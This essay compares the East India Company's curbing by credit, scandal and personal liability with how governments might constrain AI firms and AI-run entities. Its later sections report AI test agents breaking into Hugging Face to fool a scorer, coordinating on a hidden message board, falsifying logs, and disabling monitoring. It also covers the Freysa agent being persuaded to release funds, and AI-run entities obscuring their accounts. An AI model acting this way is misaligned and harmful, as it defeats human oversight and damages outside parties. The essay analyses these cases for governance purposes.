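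A little of this dependence may exist already. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to conduct offensive cyber operations. The report suggests that the agency wanted expertise it did not have, though so few engineers do not make it dependent on the company.

A state has a head start over any company that tries to raise a rival army. It already has aircraft, missiles and trained soldiers, it controls the ground under the data centres, and it makes the law. A company that wanted comparable forces would need factories, explosives and test ranges. It would have to place these on some state's territory, where satellites and inspectors could see them, and it would depend on a power supply that the state could cut.

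Forethought expects AI to speed up construction too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once production expands. But it says that all the dangers it describes require AI far more advanced than today's, and that some arise only after governments and armies have put AI systems in important positions. The disagreement is largely about how quickly better designs turn into finished weapons. As long as that step takes months of visible construction, the state's head start looks decisive against a company that tries to build its own forces.

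Superior force is much less help against subversion, because the people in charge of it can change sides. At Plassey, the ruler of Bengal had perhaps 50,000 men on his own ground, against about 3,000 under Clive. He lost largely because one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had made a secret agreement with the Company and kept his troops out of the fighting. The Company then put Mir Jafar on the throne. A state that automates its weapons may have fewer generals to bribe, but an intruder who gets into the control software could turn many weapons against the state at once.

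Forethought is mainly concerned with people who lead AI companies or governments, so its argument applies only partly to AI-run entities. The danger from a human-owned AI-run firm is much the same, with the owner in the executive's place. An ownerless entity would have to form the aim of taking power on its own. Forethought allows for a similar case, in which people stage a coup using AI systems that hide their own goals and later take power from them. A small unregistered system on four rented servers would have far less computing power than any of these scenarios assumes.

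The proposed remedies mostly aim to keep a state's forces from depending on a single supplier or commander. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several companies, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that no one person be able to direct enough military AI for a coup. Planned Obsolescence would require companies to put on sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law over the company when the two conflict, with a third party checking both. It also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but notes that a tighter race would leave them less time for safety work. A government would have to adopt such rules before any company had a decisive lead, because afterwards it might have to rely on that company's AI to check whether the company was complying.

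## Dependence on credit

By 1773 the East India Company had run out of cash and asked the British government for a loan. Nobody else would lend to it, so ministers could set conditions without using Britain's superior force.

### How the Company ran out of money

The trouble began with the apparent windfall of 1765. *From Ledger to Budget* (Mann, 2002) puts the expected surplus from the diwani at £1.5 million a year. *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth* (Smith, 1784), the last book of *The Wealth of Nations*, cites a 1768 account that put it at just over £2 million. Shareholders and ministers wanted their share immediately. The Company raised its dividend from about 6% to 10%, and in 1767 it agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year. Two acts of Parliament then held the dividend down so that the Company could pay off debt, but a new agreement in 1769 let it rise by up to one percentage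 point a year, to a maximum of 12.5%. On a capital of £3.2 million, a 12.5% dividend comes to £400,000, the same as the state's share.

Together these promises added £608,000 a year to what the Company had paid out before it acquired its territories. Smith thought it could have afforded them if its employees had wasted and stolen less. Mann's figures from the Company's records make this doubtful. Between 1754 and 1766, military operations cost £8.5 million and revenues came to only £6.3 million. Most of those years came before the diwani, but the debts kept growing afterwards. The directors could not see the debts clearly because the accounts from Calcutta arrived late and incomplete. Calcutta once left out more than £200,000 of interest payments, and the accountant in London had to work out the missing figure.

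The cash shortage arose in London, where the Company's unsold goods grew from less than £1 million in the late 1750s to nearly £3 million in 1769. The Company also had to pay bills of exchange from Bengal. An employee who wanted to send his fortune home paid it into the Calcutta treasury and received a bill, which the Company in London had to honour some months later. Officials in Calcutta could therefore spend money that the directors in London would have to find. The directors set limits on these bills in 1768 and 1769, but the Company's men in Bengal far exceeded them, according to *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009). In the spring of 1771, bills for £1 million were on their way to London, and nobody at headquarters knew. Smith put the eventual total at more than £1.2 million.

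A banking panic broke out in June 1772. Alexander Fordyce, a London banker, fled to the Continent on 9 June after betting that the Company's shares would fall. *The 1772–73 British Credit Crisis*, by the historian Paul Kosmetatos, explains that Fordyce apparently expected the Company's troubles to come to a head that summer. They did so a few months later. Twenty major firms had collapsed by the end of June, according to American Heritage's *Tea and Antipathy* (2025). The Bank of England lent more to calm the panic. Liberty Street Economics' *The First Global Credit Crisis* (2022) explains that the Bank rationed its loans because usury laws stopped it from charging higher interest.

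The Company borrowed from the Bank in September and planned to repay the loan from that month's sale of goods. Buyers were so scarce that it postponed most of the sale, and on 29 October the Bank refused to renew the loan. By 1773 the Company also owed customs duties and arrears on its annual payment to the state. It cut its dividend to 6% and asked the government to release it from the annual payment and lend it £1.4 million.

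### What the government asked in return

In 1773 Parliament passed one act to lend the Company the £1.4 million and another to set conditions on how the Company was governed. The Loan Act also suspended the annual payment and held the dividend at 6% until the Company had repaid the loan. Under a Commons resolution that Smith describes, the Company could pay a dividend of 8% once it had also reduced its bond debt to £1.5 million, but three quarters of any remaining surplus would go to the Exchequer.

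The Regulating Act created a governor-general and a Crown court, and let Parliament choose the first governor-general and his council. It raised the shareholding needed to vote from £500 to £1,000 and lengthened directors' terms from one year to four. *Adam Smith on the wretched spirit of monopoly* points out that the Company kept its trading monopoly.

Kosmetatos writes that frozen credit markets sped up the Company's loss of independence, because the government took partial control in exchange for a bailout. The crisis seems to have sped up this loss rather than started it, since parliamentary committees were already examining the Company when the crisis came, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. In 1784, Smith wrote that the Company was again begging for help to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament passed the India Act that year. The later steps did not depend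 on a credit crisis. The acts of 1813 and 1833 came when the charter was up for renewal, and the transfer of 1858 followed a rebellion. Credit probably mattered most in the early stages, when the Company's friends in Parliament might otherwise have blocked reform.

### When a state has creditor leverage

A lender can dictate terms only if the borrower has nowhere else to go. For a state, that is the case when

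*N* > *E* + *L*

Here *N* is the cash an entity must pay over some period, *E* is what it can raise from its own earnings and savings, and *L* is what lenders beyond the state's influence will supply. The state must also be willing to lend, because otherwise the entity fails.

The period matters a lot. The Company had warehouses full of goods and might have paid its debts over several years, but in autumn 1772 it needed cash for the bills from Bengal and the Bank's loan, and goods that nobody was buying added little to *E*. Its *L* was close to zero. Amsterdam was the obvious place to borrow abroad, but investors there had taken out loans backed by Company shares. Berre and Kosmetatos (2025), in *Anglo–Dutch financial connections and contrasts in the late eighteenth century*, conclude that demands for more cash on these loans were the main link between the London and Amsterdam crises. The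 Company's troubles thus helped damage the market where it might have borrowed. The £1.4 million it asked for is a reasonable estimate of the gap.

The government had also increased *N*. Five years of the annual £400,000 payment would total £2 million, more than the Company borrowed in 1773. A state can therefore create some leverage of this kind by taxing an entity, even one that has never borrowed.

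OpenAI is a useful modern case, although people run it. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was planning to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the company, gives its revenue as $14 billion. Even five times that much a year would not cover the computing bill, let alone salaries, so *N* is larger than *E* unless revenue grows very quickly.

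OpenAI's *L* is large, though. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, alongside $350 billion in chip financing. Those two sums alone match the whole computing budget reported in February, so either the plans have grown or some payments run past 2030.

As long as private backers offer money on this scale, Washington has little creditor leverage over OpenAI. The government has some influence over Nvidia, which needs licences to export its best chips to some countries, but pressuring a private lender is a much less direct form of control than refusing a loan. Washington could still gain leverage quickly. The Bank lent to the Company only weeks before turning it away, and the investors behind AI firms share many of the same risks, so they could all withdraw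 together.

The US government has already influenced OpenAI without lending it money. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model in June 2026 at the administration's request.

A small AI-run entity could avoid the problem. The system on four rented servers described earlier would pay about $700,000 a year in rent. If it earned $900,000, *N* would be less than *E* even if nobody would lend to it. Its income would have to fall by more than 22% before it ran short, and it could then give up two servers and halve the rent. The Company could not shrink like this, because it had an army to pay and bills its own officials had already signed.

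Reaching that position is the harder part. An ownerless entity needs someone to provide its first funds, and after that it has to earn its own income. LoPucki suggested in 2018 that AI researchers might already have solved the income problem, because programs good enough to win at chess and Go could probably run profitable businesses. The losses at Andon Market suggest that this was premature. But an entity selling software or data would not have to rent a shop, so those losses are weak evidence about whether a purely digital business could break even.

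### What an entity without debts still needs

A registered firm that never borrows still needs a bank account, which a court can freeze. It also needs courts to enforce its agreements, or others won't trust it with more than an immediate exchange. A supplier that gives customers 30 days to pay, for example, wants someone it can sue if they don't. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent avoided part of this problem by collecting payment before it ordered goods.

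Tax gives the state more leverage over a registered firm. A profitable firm normally owes tax every year, so the state becomes its creditor without lending it anything and can seize its assets if it doesn't pay. Losing a favourable tax status could also turn a small profit into a loss. This leverage applies to ownerless entities as much as to firms that people own, provided the authorities can find the assets. Rules that require supervised accounts could strengthen it.

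An unregistered system could not use a bank and would probably use crypto-assets. If it wanted a steady price, it would choose a stablecoin, a token that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. This would bring back much of the dependence, because the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can stop any address from moving their tokens. In August 2022 Circle froze tokens at addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto-assets came from. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million that American investigators had linked to a trafficking and fraud ring in South-East Asia. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires the issuers it covers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

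Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company can freeze it at the source. A government has to obtain the secret key or wait until the holder tries to exchange bitcoin for ordinary money at a business the government regulates. However, the holder risks a fall in bitcoin's price, which dropped by nearly two thirds in 2022. An entity that had set aside a year's server rent in bitcoin at the start of that year would have had enough for a little over four months by the end.

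The best-known AI agents with crypto-assets are less independent than they appear. One is Truth Terminal, a language model that posts on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and admirers sent it tokens that were for a time worth more than $1 million. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so a court could have issued orders to him.

Another agent, Freysa, really could send money but was instructed never to do so. People paid to send it messages trying to get it to release its funds, and in November 2024 one of them persuaded it to hand over the entire pot, about $47,000. Newer models would probably be harder to trick, but an agent that controls its own money has to resist every thief who can contact it, and it has no bank to reverse a payment.

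Crypto-assets could remove most of a system's dependence on banks if it sells digital services and rents computers from hosts that accept crypto-assets. They help much less if the system needs premises, employees or suppliers who give credit. LoPucki expects ownerless entities to do best in crime, because they have no bodies to imprison. Excluding an entity from banks and courts might push it further towards crime, because its competitors there can't rely on courts either. A state that cuts an entity off from ordinary finance could therefore find it harder to see what the entity is doing.

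### When the debtor gains leverage

The rescue of 1773 also gave the British government a reason to help the Company sell tea. The Company had 15 million pounds (by weight) in storage according to *The Regulating Act for India, 1773*, or 18 million according to American Heritage. The American colonies were a promising market, but about 85% of the tea there was smuggled Dutch tea.

In May 1773 the Tea Act let the Company sell tea through its own agents in the colonies and refunded the duties it had paid to import the tea into England. Previously, the law had required the Company to auction its tea in England, and merchants shipped it on to America. The changes made the Company's tea cheap enough to undercut the smugglers, but they also threatened American merchants' business, and the government kept the colonists' tax of threepence on each pound of tea. In December, protesters in Boston threw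 a shipment into the harbour.

American Heritage argues that the Bank's refusal of October 1772 set off events that made the American Revolution inevitable. Kosmetatos calls the connection an amusing chain of coincidences, a view that is easier to accept because the quarrel over taxation was already years old. Still, Parliament had changed colonial trade law for a company that owed it money. Talking Points Memo, an American news site, calls the act a bailout in its own right. The Company's interests and the government's had become nearly the same, so it is hard to say how much the Company had pressed for the change and how much the government was protecting its own loan.

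The Commutation Act of 1784 gave the Company more help by cutting the tax on tea from 120% to 12.5%. Mann describes the Act as a measure to make the Company's trade more buoyant, and writes that the Company's accumulated debt eventually became a kind of national debt, which grew considerably until the 1820s. Another of Smith's objections to the rescue was that if three quarters of any surplus went to the Exchequer, the Company's employees had even less reason to produce one, and the shareholders might prefer to let their own people waste or embezzle it.

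A rescuer can insist on conditions only if the borrower believes the rescuer might refuse to lend. Suppose a firm's collapse would cost the public $300 billion and a rescue would cost $100 billion. The government would prefer a rescue without conditions to no rescue, and the firm's managers can work this out. They usually don't hold out for such a rescue because in a collapse they would lose their jobs and the owners would lose their shares. The Company's shareholders faced that loss in 1772.

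This pressure should still work on a human-owned AI-run firm, whose owners can order it to accept the terms or replace the AI manager. It is less dependable when the entity has no owners. The AI system running it might care a great deal about keeping the entity going, or not at all, depending on how its developers trained it. If the AI did not care, and a country relied on the entity for something like hospital supplies, the government would worry more about the threat of bankruptcy than the AI would.

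### Public backing for AI investment

In the United States, this concern has so far been about AI developers run by people. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the company's investments, then quickly withdrew the remark. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government should not offer guarantees and that the market would deal with OpenAI if its bets went wrong. But OpenAI had also asked the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand America's industrial capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because helping companies build power plants or chip factories is different from guaranteeing OpenAI's own debts. The difference may be small in practice, though, since cheaper power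 and chips would lower OpenAI's costs.

By mid-2026 the discussion had moved from loans to shares. OpenAI was in talks to give the federal government 5% of the company, a stake worth nearly $43 billion at the time, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted every American AI developer to put the same share into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. The proposal was at an early stage in July, and the fund would probably require an act of Congress.

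Supporters see it as a way to share gains that the public helped make possible. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, told Reuters that the public should share in the returns because AI relies on public data, research and infrastructure. The Blaze objects that future governments would justify every subsidy or bailout as protection for the public's investment. The Decoder, writing from a less partisan position, shares this worry and adds that close ties to the government could shield OpenAI from regulation.

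The critics' worry seems well founded for a stake without control. A small holding in a dividend-paying fund would make voters care about AI firms' share prices but would not necessarily let the government change how the firms behave. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing in June 2026 would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies and giving the government votes and board seats. That is closer to the bargain of 1773, in which Parliament gained a say in who governed Bengal. The bill would also give the public far more to lose if AI shares fell.

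Earlier American deals suggest other ways to separate financial stakes from control. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, the government took large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG when it rescued them, and sold the stakes once the firms had recovered. It has described its recent stakes in Intel and the mining company MP Materials, neither of which was close to collapse, as long-term holdings for national security. In U.S. Steel it holds a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures but carries no ordinary ownership. A similar share in an AI firm would give the government some control without exposing the Treasury to changes in the firm's share price.

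## Scandal and loss of legitimacy

The Commons set up a select committee on the East India Company in April 1772, two months before the banking panic. By then Londoners had spent about a year reading of a famine in Bengal and the fortunes Company men were bringing home.

### How Bengal became a scandal in London

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769. The famine that followed killed as many as ten million people, a third of the population, according to the Environment & Society Portal, though nobody counted the dead and some historians put the number much lower. The East India Company held the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's revenue, and went on collecting taxes throughout. Warren Hastings told the directors in 1772 that Bengal had yielded more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

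News of the famine caused little stir at first. *No Occasion for Coffins* (Morrisette 2010), a graduate student's survey of the London press, finds only a few accounts, often copied from paper to paper, and an early concern with the price of Company shares. In 1771 several papers printed an anonymous letter from a Company employee in Calcutta. He accused his colleagues of buying up rice as soon as the drought threatened, at 120 to 140 seers to the rupee (a seer is a little under a kilogram), and selling it at 15 seers to the rupee, eight or nine times the price they had paid. He also described dogs and vultures eating the dead in the streets.

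Company employees who came home rich became familiar villains to British readers, who called them "nabobs", from an Indian title for a governor. A 1771 magazine, quoted by History Today, defined a nabob as someone who had got "the fortune of an Asiatic prince" by fraud and cruelty and returned to show it off. Samuel Foote's comedy *The Nabob* brought the character to the London stage in 1772. That year William Bolts, a merchant whom the Company had deported from Bengal, published a long attack on its government there. Bolts had a grudge and had made a fortune in Bengal himself, but he could supply names and documents. Writers continued to publish work about the famine for years. John Scott's poem "Serim; or, the Artificial Famine" came out in 1782, and Islam (2023), in *Poetry as Resistance*, reads it as a British protest against British actions, though one that relied on stereotypes of Bengalis.

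It is less clear what angered people. The historian David Arnold, whom Morrisette discusses, thinks the Company's critics worried about the corruption of British morals and liberties and cared little about Indians. Morrisette replies that a small but vocal group did see a humanitarian disaster. Both motives were probably present, but fear for Britain seems more likely to have moved MPs. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes a widespread fear that nabobs and those who took their bribes would form an unbeatable East Indian interest in Parliament.

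Parliamentary committees then investigated the rumours. The select committee of 1772–73, under Burgoyne, questioned Clive and other Company men, while a separate secret committee examined the Company's accounts. Both printed reports, so critics could quote testimony instead of an anonymous letter. Two more committees sat between 1781 and 1783. Edmund Burke was the leading figure on one of them and used it to examine how the directors dealt with their men in India and how those men handled the revenue, the courts and the army. Its findings later contributed to the trial of Hastings.

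### Whether outrage caused the reforms

For misconduct to lead to reform in this way, someone has to suffer harm and a witness has to record it. The account has to reach the public, who need someone to blame, and a legislature has to be able to act. In Bengal, the witnesses were Company employees who wrote letters and came home. The Company was also unusually easy to blame. As Travers (2007) describes, Britons already found it anomalous that a trading company was acting as an Indian ruler.

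The committee of 1772 came before the panic, which suggests that outrage helped start the inquiry. The Regulating Act also suggests that outrage had an influence. It banned the governor-general, his council and the judges from accepting presents, which did nothing for the Company's solvency but addressed the main complaint about nabobs. Yet the act passed only when the Company needed a loan. The India Act of 1784 also followed both a long run of damaging reports and a cash shortage, so the effects of scandal and financial trouble cannot be separated in either case.

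Later events make it easier to separate the effect of outrage from the effects of debt and charter renewals. A famine around Agra in 1837–38 played a significant part in starting wider debates about Company rule, according to *British Humanitarian Political Economy and Famine in India, 1838–1842* (2020). But the Company was not asking for a rescue, its charter had about fifteen years left, and it kept its territories for another two decades. Parliament took them in 1858 after a rebellion, when British anger was mostly about the killing of British people. Outrage seems to have influenced what Parliament put in its laws and which questions it asked, while debt, charter renewals and the rebellion did more to determine when it acted.

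### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, they discovered each other and set up a shared message board.

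Two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated afterwards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

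Hugging Face, the victim, found out about the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the main activity ended. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but not whose system it was. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

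OpenAI could have known about the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know this, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

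Other cases came out over the following months. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says in its defence that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. If so, there is less reason to single out OpenAI and more reason for rules that cover the whole industry.

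### What governments did

American officials quickly questioned OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions in September and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Democrats had questions too. Fifteen states demanded more openness. One announcement, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly says that OpenAI had released the experimental model.

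At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry.

California went furthest, serving OpenAI with a subpoena in October and suing it on 16 November. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not mean that the agent attacked anyone. Smalley's (2026) *California sues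 OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports.

California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. A court might count violations differently, though, and California also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter far more.

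By December nothing comparable to the Regulating Act had become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes mandatory federal incident reports and audits as still only proposals. A California law in force since January 2026 already required large developers to report certain serious incidents, but it predated the intrusion. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many investigations that members have promised to open once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 and Democrats gain the power to subpoena. Parliament passed the Regulating Act more than a year after it set up its first committee in 1772, so it is too early to conclude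 that the scandal has failed to produce a comparable law.

### Where the process could break down

California's case against OpenAI depends on the company being run by people. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed talk of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. He could make the same argument against the owners of an AI-run firm. But an AI-run entity with no owners would have no staff whose culture he could blame. He might pursue the developer of its model, but the developer could reasonably answer that it had sold the model years earlier and had no say in how the entity used it.

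People also seem to follow a scandal more closely when it is about a person. The nabobs, for example, gave Parliament individuals to summon.

Some harms would never become a scandal. Suppose an AI-run entity overcharged ten million customers by $3 a month. It would take $360 million a year, but each customer would lose only $36, too little for most people to investigate or even notice. A famine leaves corpses in the street, while overcharging like this has to be found in the entity's accounts. Regulators and class-action lawyers do find such overcharging, but they need access to the accounts to do it.

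An AI-run entity might keep those accounts in a form only it could read. The agents at OpenAI wrote much of their reasoning in rough English, which let investigators follow it, but a system that dealt mostly with other programs would have little need to write in English. An entity might also interfere with the people watching it. OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court can order a firm's owners to hand over records and explain them, but it would have to find an unregistered system's servers itself, and might be unable to read the files if they were encrypted.

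Shame may also have less effect on AI-run entities. Nabobs wanted country estates, seats in Parliament and the good opinion of their neighbours, so ridicule hurt them. An AI-run entity with a bad reputation could trade under a new name. It would still lose business if customers recognised it and left, so reputation is a real constraint on a shop or a bank but a weak one on a system that sells computing services anonymously.

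Customers might also stay because they need the service. Britons could live without the Company's government of Bengal, and they could buy smuggled tea. California is more dependent on its AI companies. The L.A. Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, so depending on an industry does not always stop a government from acting against it. But he asked the court to change how OpenAI works, not to close it, and a state whose hospitals relied on an AI-run entity would have even more reason not to seek closure.

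### Why logs may reveal more than letters did

AI-run entities would arguably be easier to expose than the Company was. Parliament depended on accounts that took months to arrive by sea and on witnesses who had often profited from what they described. Computers record actions as they happen. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and used AI to analyse them in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, some of which showed agents recognising that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and going ahead anyway. Parliamentary committees had no comparable record of what Company officials were thinking when they bought rice.

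Logs help only if someone reads them, though, and OpenAI had relevant logs for weeks before it understood them. Logs can also be wrong, and the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of some records. OpenAI also controlled much of the investigators' access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, which let them see more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from what they published. They say the report notes any important removals. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, with deep access to the developer's systems, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

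The most useful logs in July belonged to the victim. This is encouraging, because a bank, a computer host or a company under attack keeps its own records whether or not the entity on the other side has owners. Investigators could use such records even against an unregistered system, as long as the harm was large enough to prompt an investigation. They would also need tools to analyze them. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to switch to an openly published model on its own machines, and a government without one could run into the same problem.

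Governments can also produce evidence through their own tests. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots and found that each could produce information useful for planning a terrorist attack. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans hearings on the results. OpenAI objected that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. A regulator could test an AI-run entity in the same way, by posing as customers through thousands of test accounts and comparing the prices offered to each. This would reveal the $3 overcharge without access to the entity's records.

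## Officers who could be punished

Courts could imprison the men who ran the East India Company, though not the company itself. Most of the officials who made decisions in India planned to retire to Britain, where the courts could try them. Parliament gave itself wide powers to punish these officials, but it rarely used those powers and failed to convict the two most famous men.

Until the 1770s the Company mostly disciplined its own employees. In 1764 the directors sent new contracts that required employees to hand over any present worth more than 4,000 rupees, roughly £450. The contracts reached Calcutta in January 1765. The council there put off signing them, and within weeks its members and their colleagues had taken presents worth nearly £140,000 from Bengal's new ruler.

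### The case against Clive

In May 1773 Burgoyne asked the Commons to declare that Clive had obtained £234,000 when the Company replaced Bengal's ruler in 1757, and that he had abused his powers in doing so. The House had already agreed that officials had no right to keep what they won with the state's forces. Clive replied that no law or order had forbidden such presents at the time.

The House accepted the sum as a fact but voted 155 to 95 to drop the censure. It then added, without a vote, that Clive had rendered "great and meritorious services" to his country. Many MPs admired him, and it was awkward to condemn how he had won Bengal while claiming Bengal for the state. Clive kept his fortune. He died in November 1774, probably by suicide. He had suffered from depression and illness for years, so it is hard to say how much the inquiry contributed.

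### New offences and the power of recall

Later officials could not use Clive's defence, because Parliament wrote the missing rules. An act of 1770 let the Court of King's Bench in London try Company employees for oppression committed overseas. The Regulating Act banned all civil and military officers in India from taking presents, and those who did had to forfeit twice the value. The India Act of 1784 treated taking presents as extortion and made officials who came home declare on oath what property they had brought back. It also set up a special court of judges, peers and MPs to try offences committed in India. Parliament repealed the declaration requirement two years later, after Company men protested, and the special court seems never to have tried anyone.

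Ordinary courts did a little more. In 1776 members of the Madras council arrested their own governor, Lord Pigot, who died in custody. King's Bench convicted four of them and fined each £1,000, which they could easily afford. Private lawsuits could do officers more harm. Armenian merchants sued Harry Verelst, a former governor of Bengal, in London for imprisoning them. They won damages, and litigation helped to ruin him.

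Recalling an official was simpler than convicting him because it required no proof of a crime. At first, though, the Company's shareholders could prevent a recall. When the Commons called for the recall of Warren Hastings, the governor-general, in 1782, the directors agreed, but the shareholders voted to keep him. The India Act removed this obstacle by letting the Crown recall any official itself.

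### The impeachment of Hastings

Hastings came home in 1785. Two years later the Commons impeached him, which meant that MPs prosecuted him before the House of Lords. Burke led the prosecution. The Commons approved twenty articles of charge, but the prosecutors argued only some of them, on four main subjects:

- Hastings had demanded ever larger payments from the raja of Benares and driven him to revolt.
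- He had helped the ruler of Awadh, a Company ally, to seize treasure from the ruler's own mother and grandmother.
- He had taken presents.
- He had awarded Company contracts on corrupt terms.

Hastings's trial opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795. The Lords sat for just under 150 days, and only 29 peers felt able to vote at the end. They acquitted him on every charge. His defence had cost about £71,000, most of what he had saved in India. The Company then granted him £4,000 a year and lent him £50,000 without interest, so the organisation whose conduct was at issue paid much of the cost of the defence. Companies today commonly cover their directors' legal costs through insurance.

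This record looks like a weak deterrent judged by convictions, but a stronger one judged by the harm an accusation could do. An official who read about Hastings would have learned that he could be acquitted and still lose seven years and a fortune, but also that this happened to very few people.

Historians disagree about how much conduct changed. Officials took fewer presents after the 1780s, but Lord Cornwallis, who governed from 1786, also raised salaries and banned revenue officers from private trade, so the effect of fear is hard to separate from that of better pay. Nicholas Dirks, in *The Scandal of Empire* (2006), argues that the trial put the blame on one man and made the empire itself look respectable. Later conquests fit his argument. The India Act had declared conquest against the nation's wishes, yet Lord Wellesley conquered large territories between 1798 and 1805, and an attempt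 to bring charges against him failed. Personal liability probably did more to reduce private corruption than to restrain the Company's use of power.

### Firms with human owners

To punish someone for a company's act, a court has to identify who decided on it, and that person has to fear losing liberty, money or reputation. Clive and Hastings met both conditions because they had made the important decisions themselves and wanted to live in England as respected men.

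The owners and directors of a human-owned AI-run firm fear all of these losses, but they may not have chosen the act or known about it. The Company's directors were often in this position, and Parliament concentrated on the officials in India who had made the decisions. In an AI-run firm, software has replaced those officials, so the only people left to punish are the owners and directors, who can most plausibly claim ignorance.

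Owners would still have to pay for much of the damage. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) find in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the question. The law usually attributes harm done by an object or animal to a person. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite even if the owner did nothing wrong. If Luna illegally dismissed a worker at Andon Market, the worker could sue Andon Labs.

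Limited liability normally caps what owners can lose at their stake in the firm. Arbel and colleagues list several exceptions. Courts can make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little money for its risks, mixed its money with their own, or used it to hide a fraud. Limited liability also doesn't protect an owner who ordered the wrongful act or someone who negligently built a dangerous system. Trowers & Hamlins point out that directors in England can also be prosecuted, disqualified, or held personally liable for wrongful trading.

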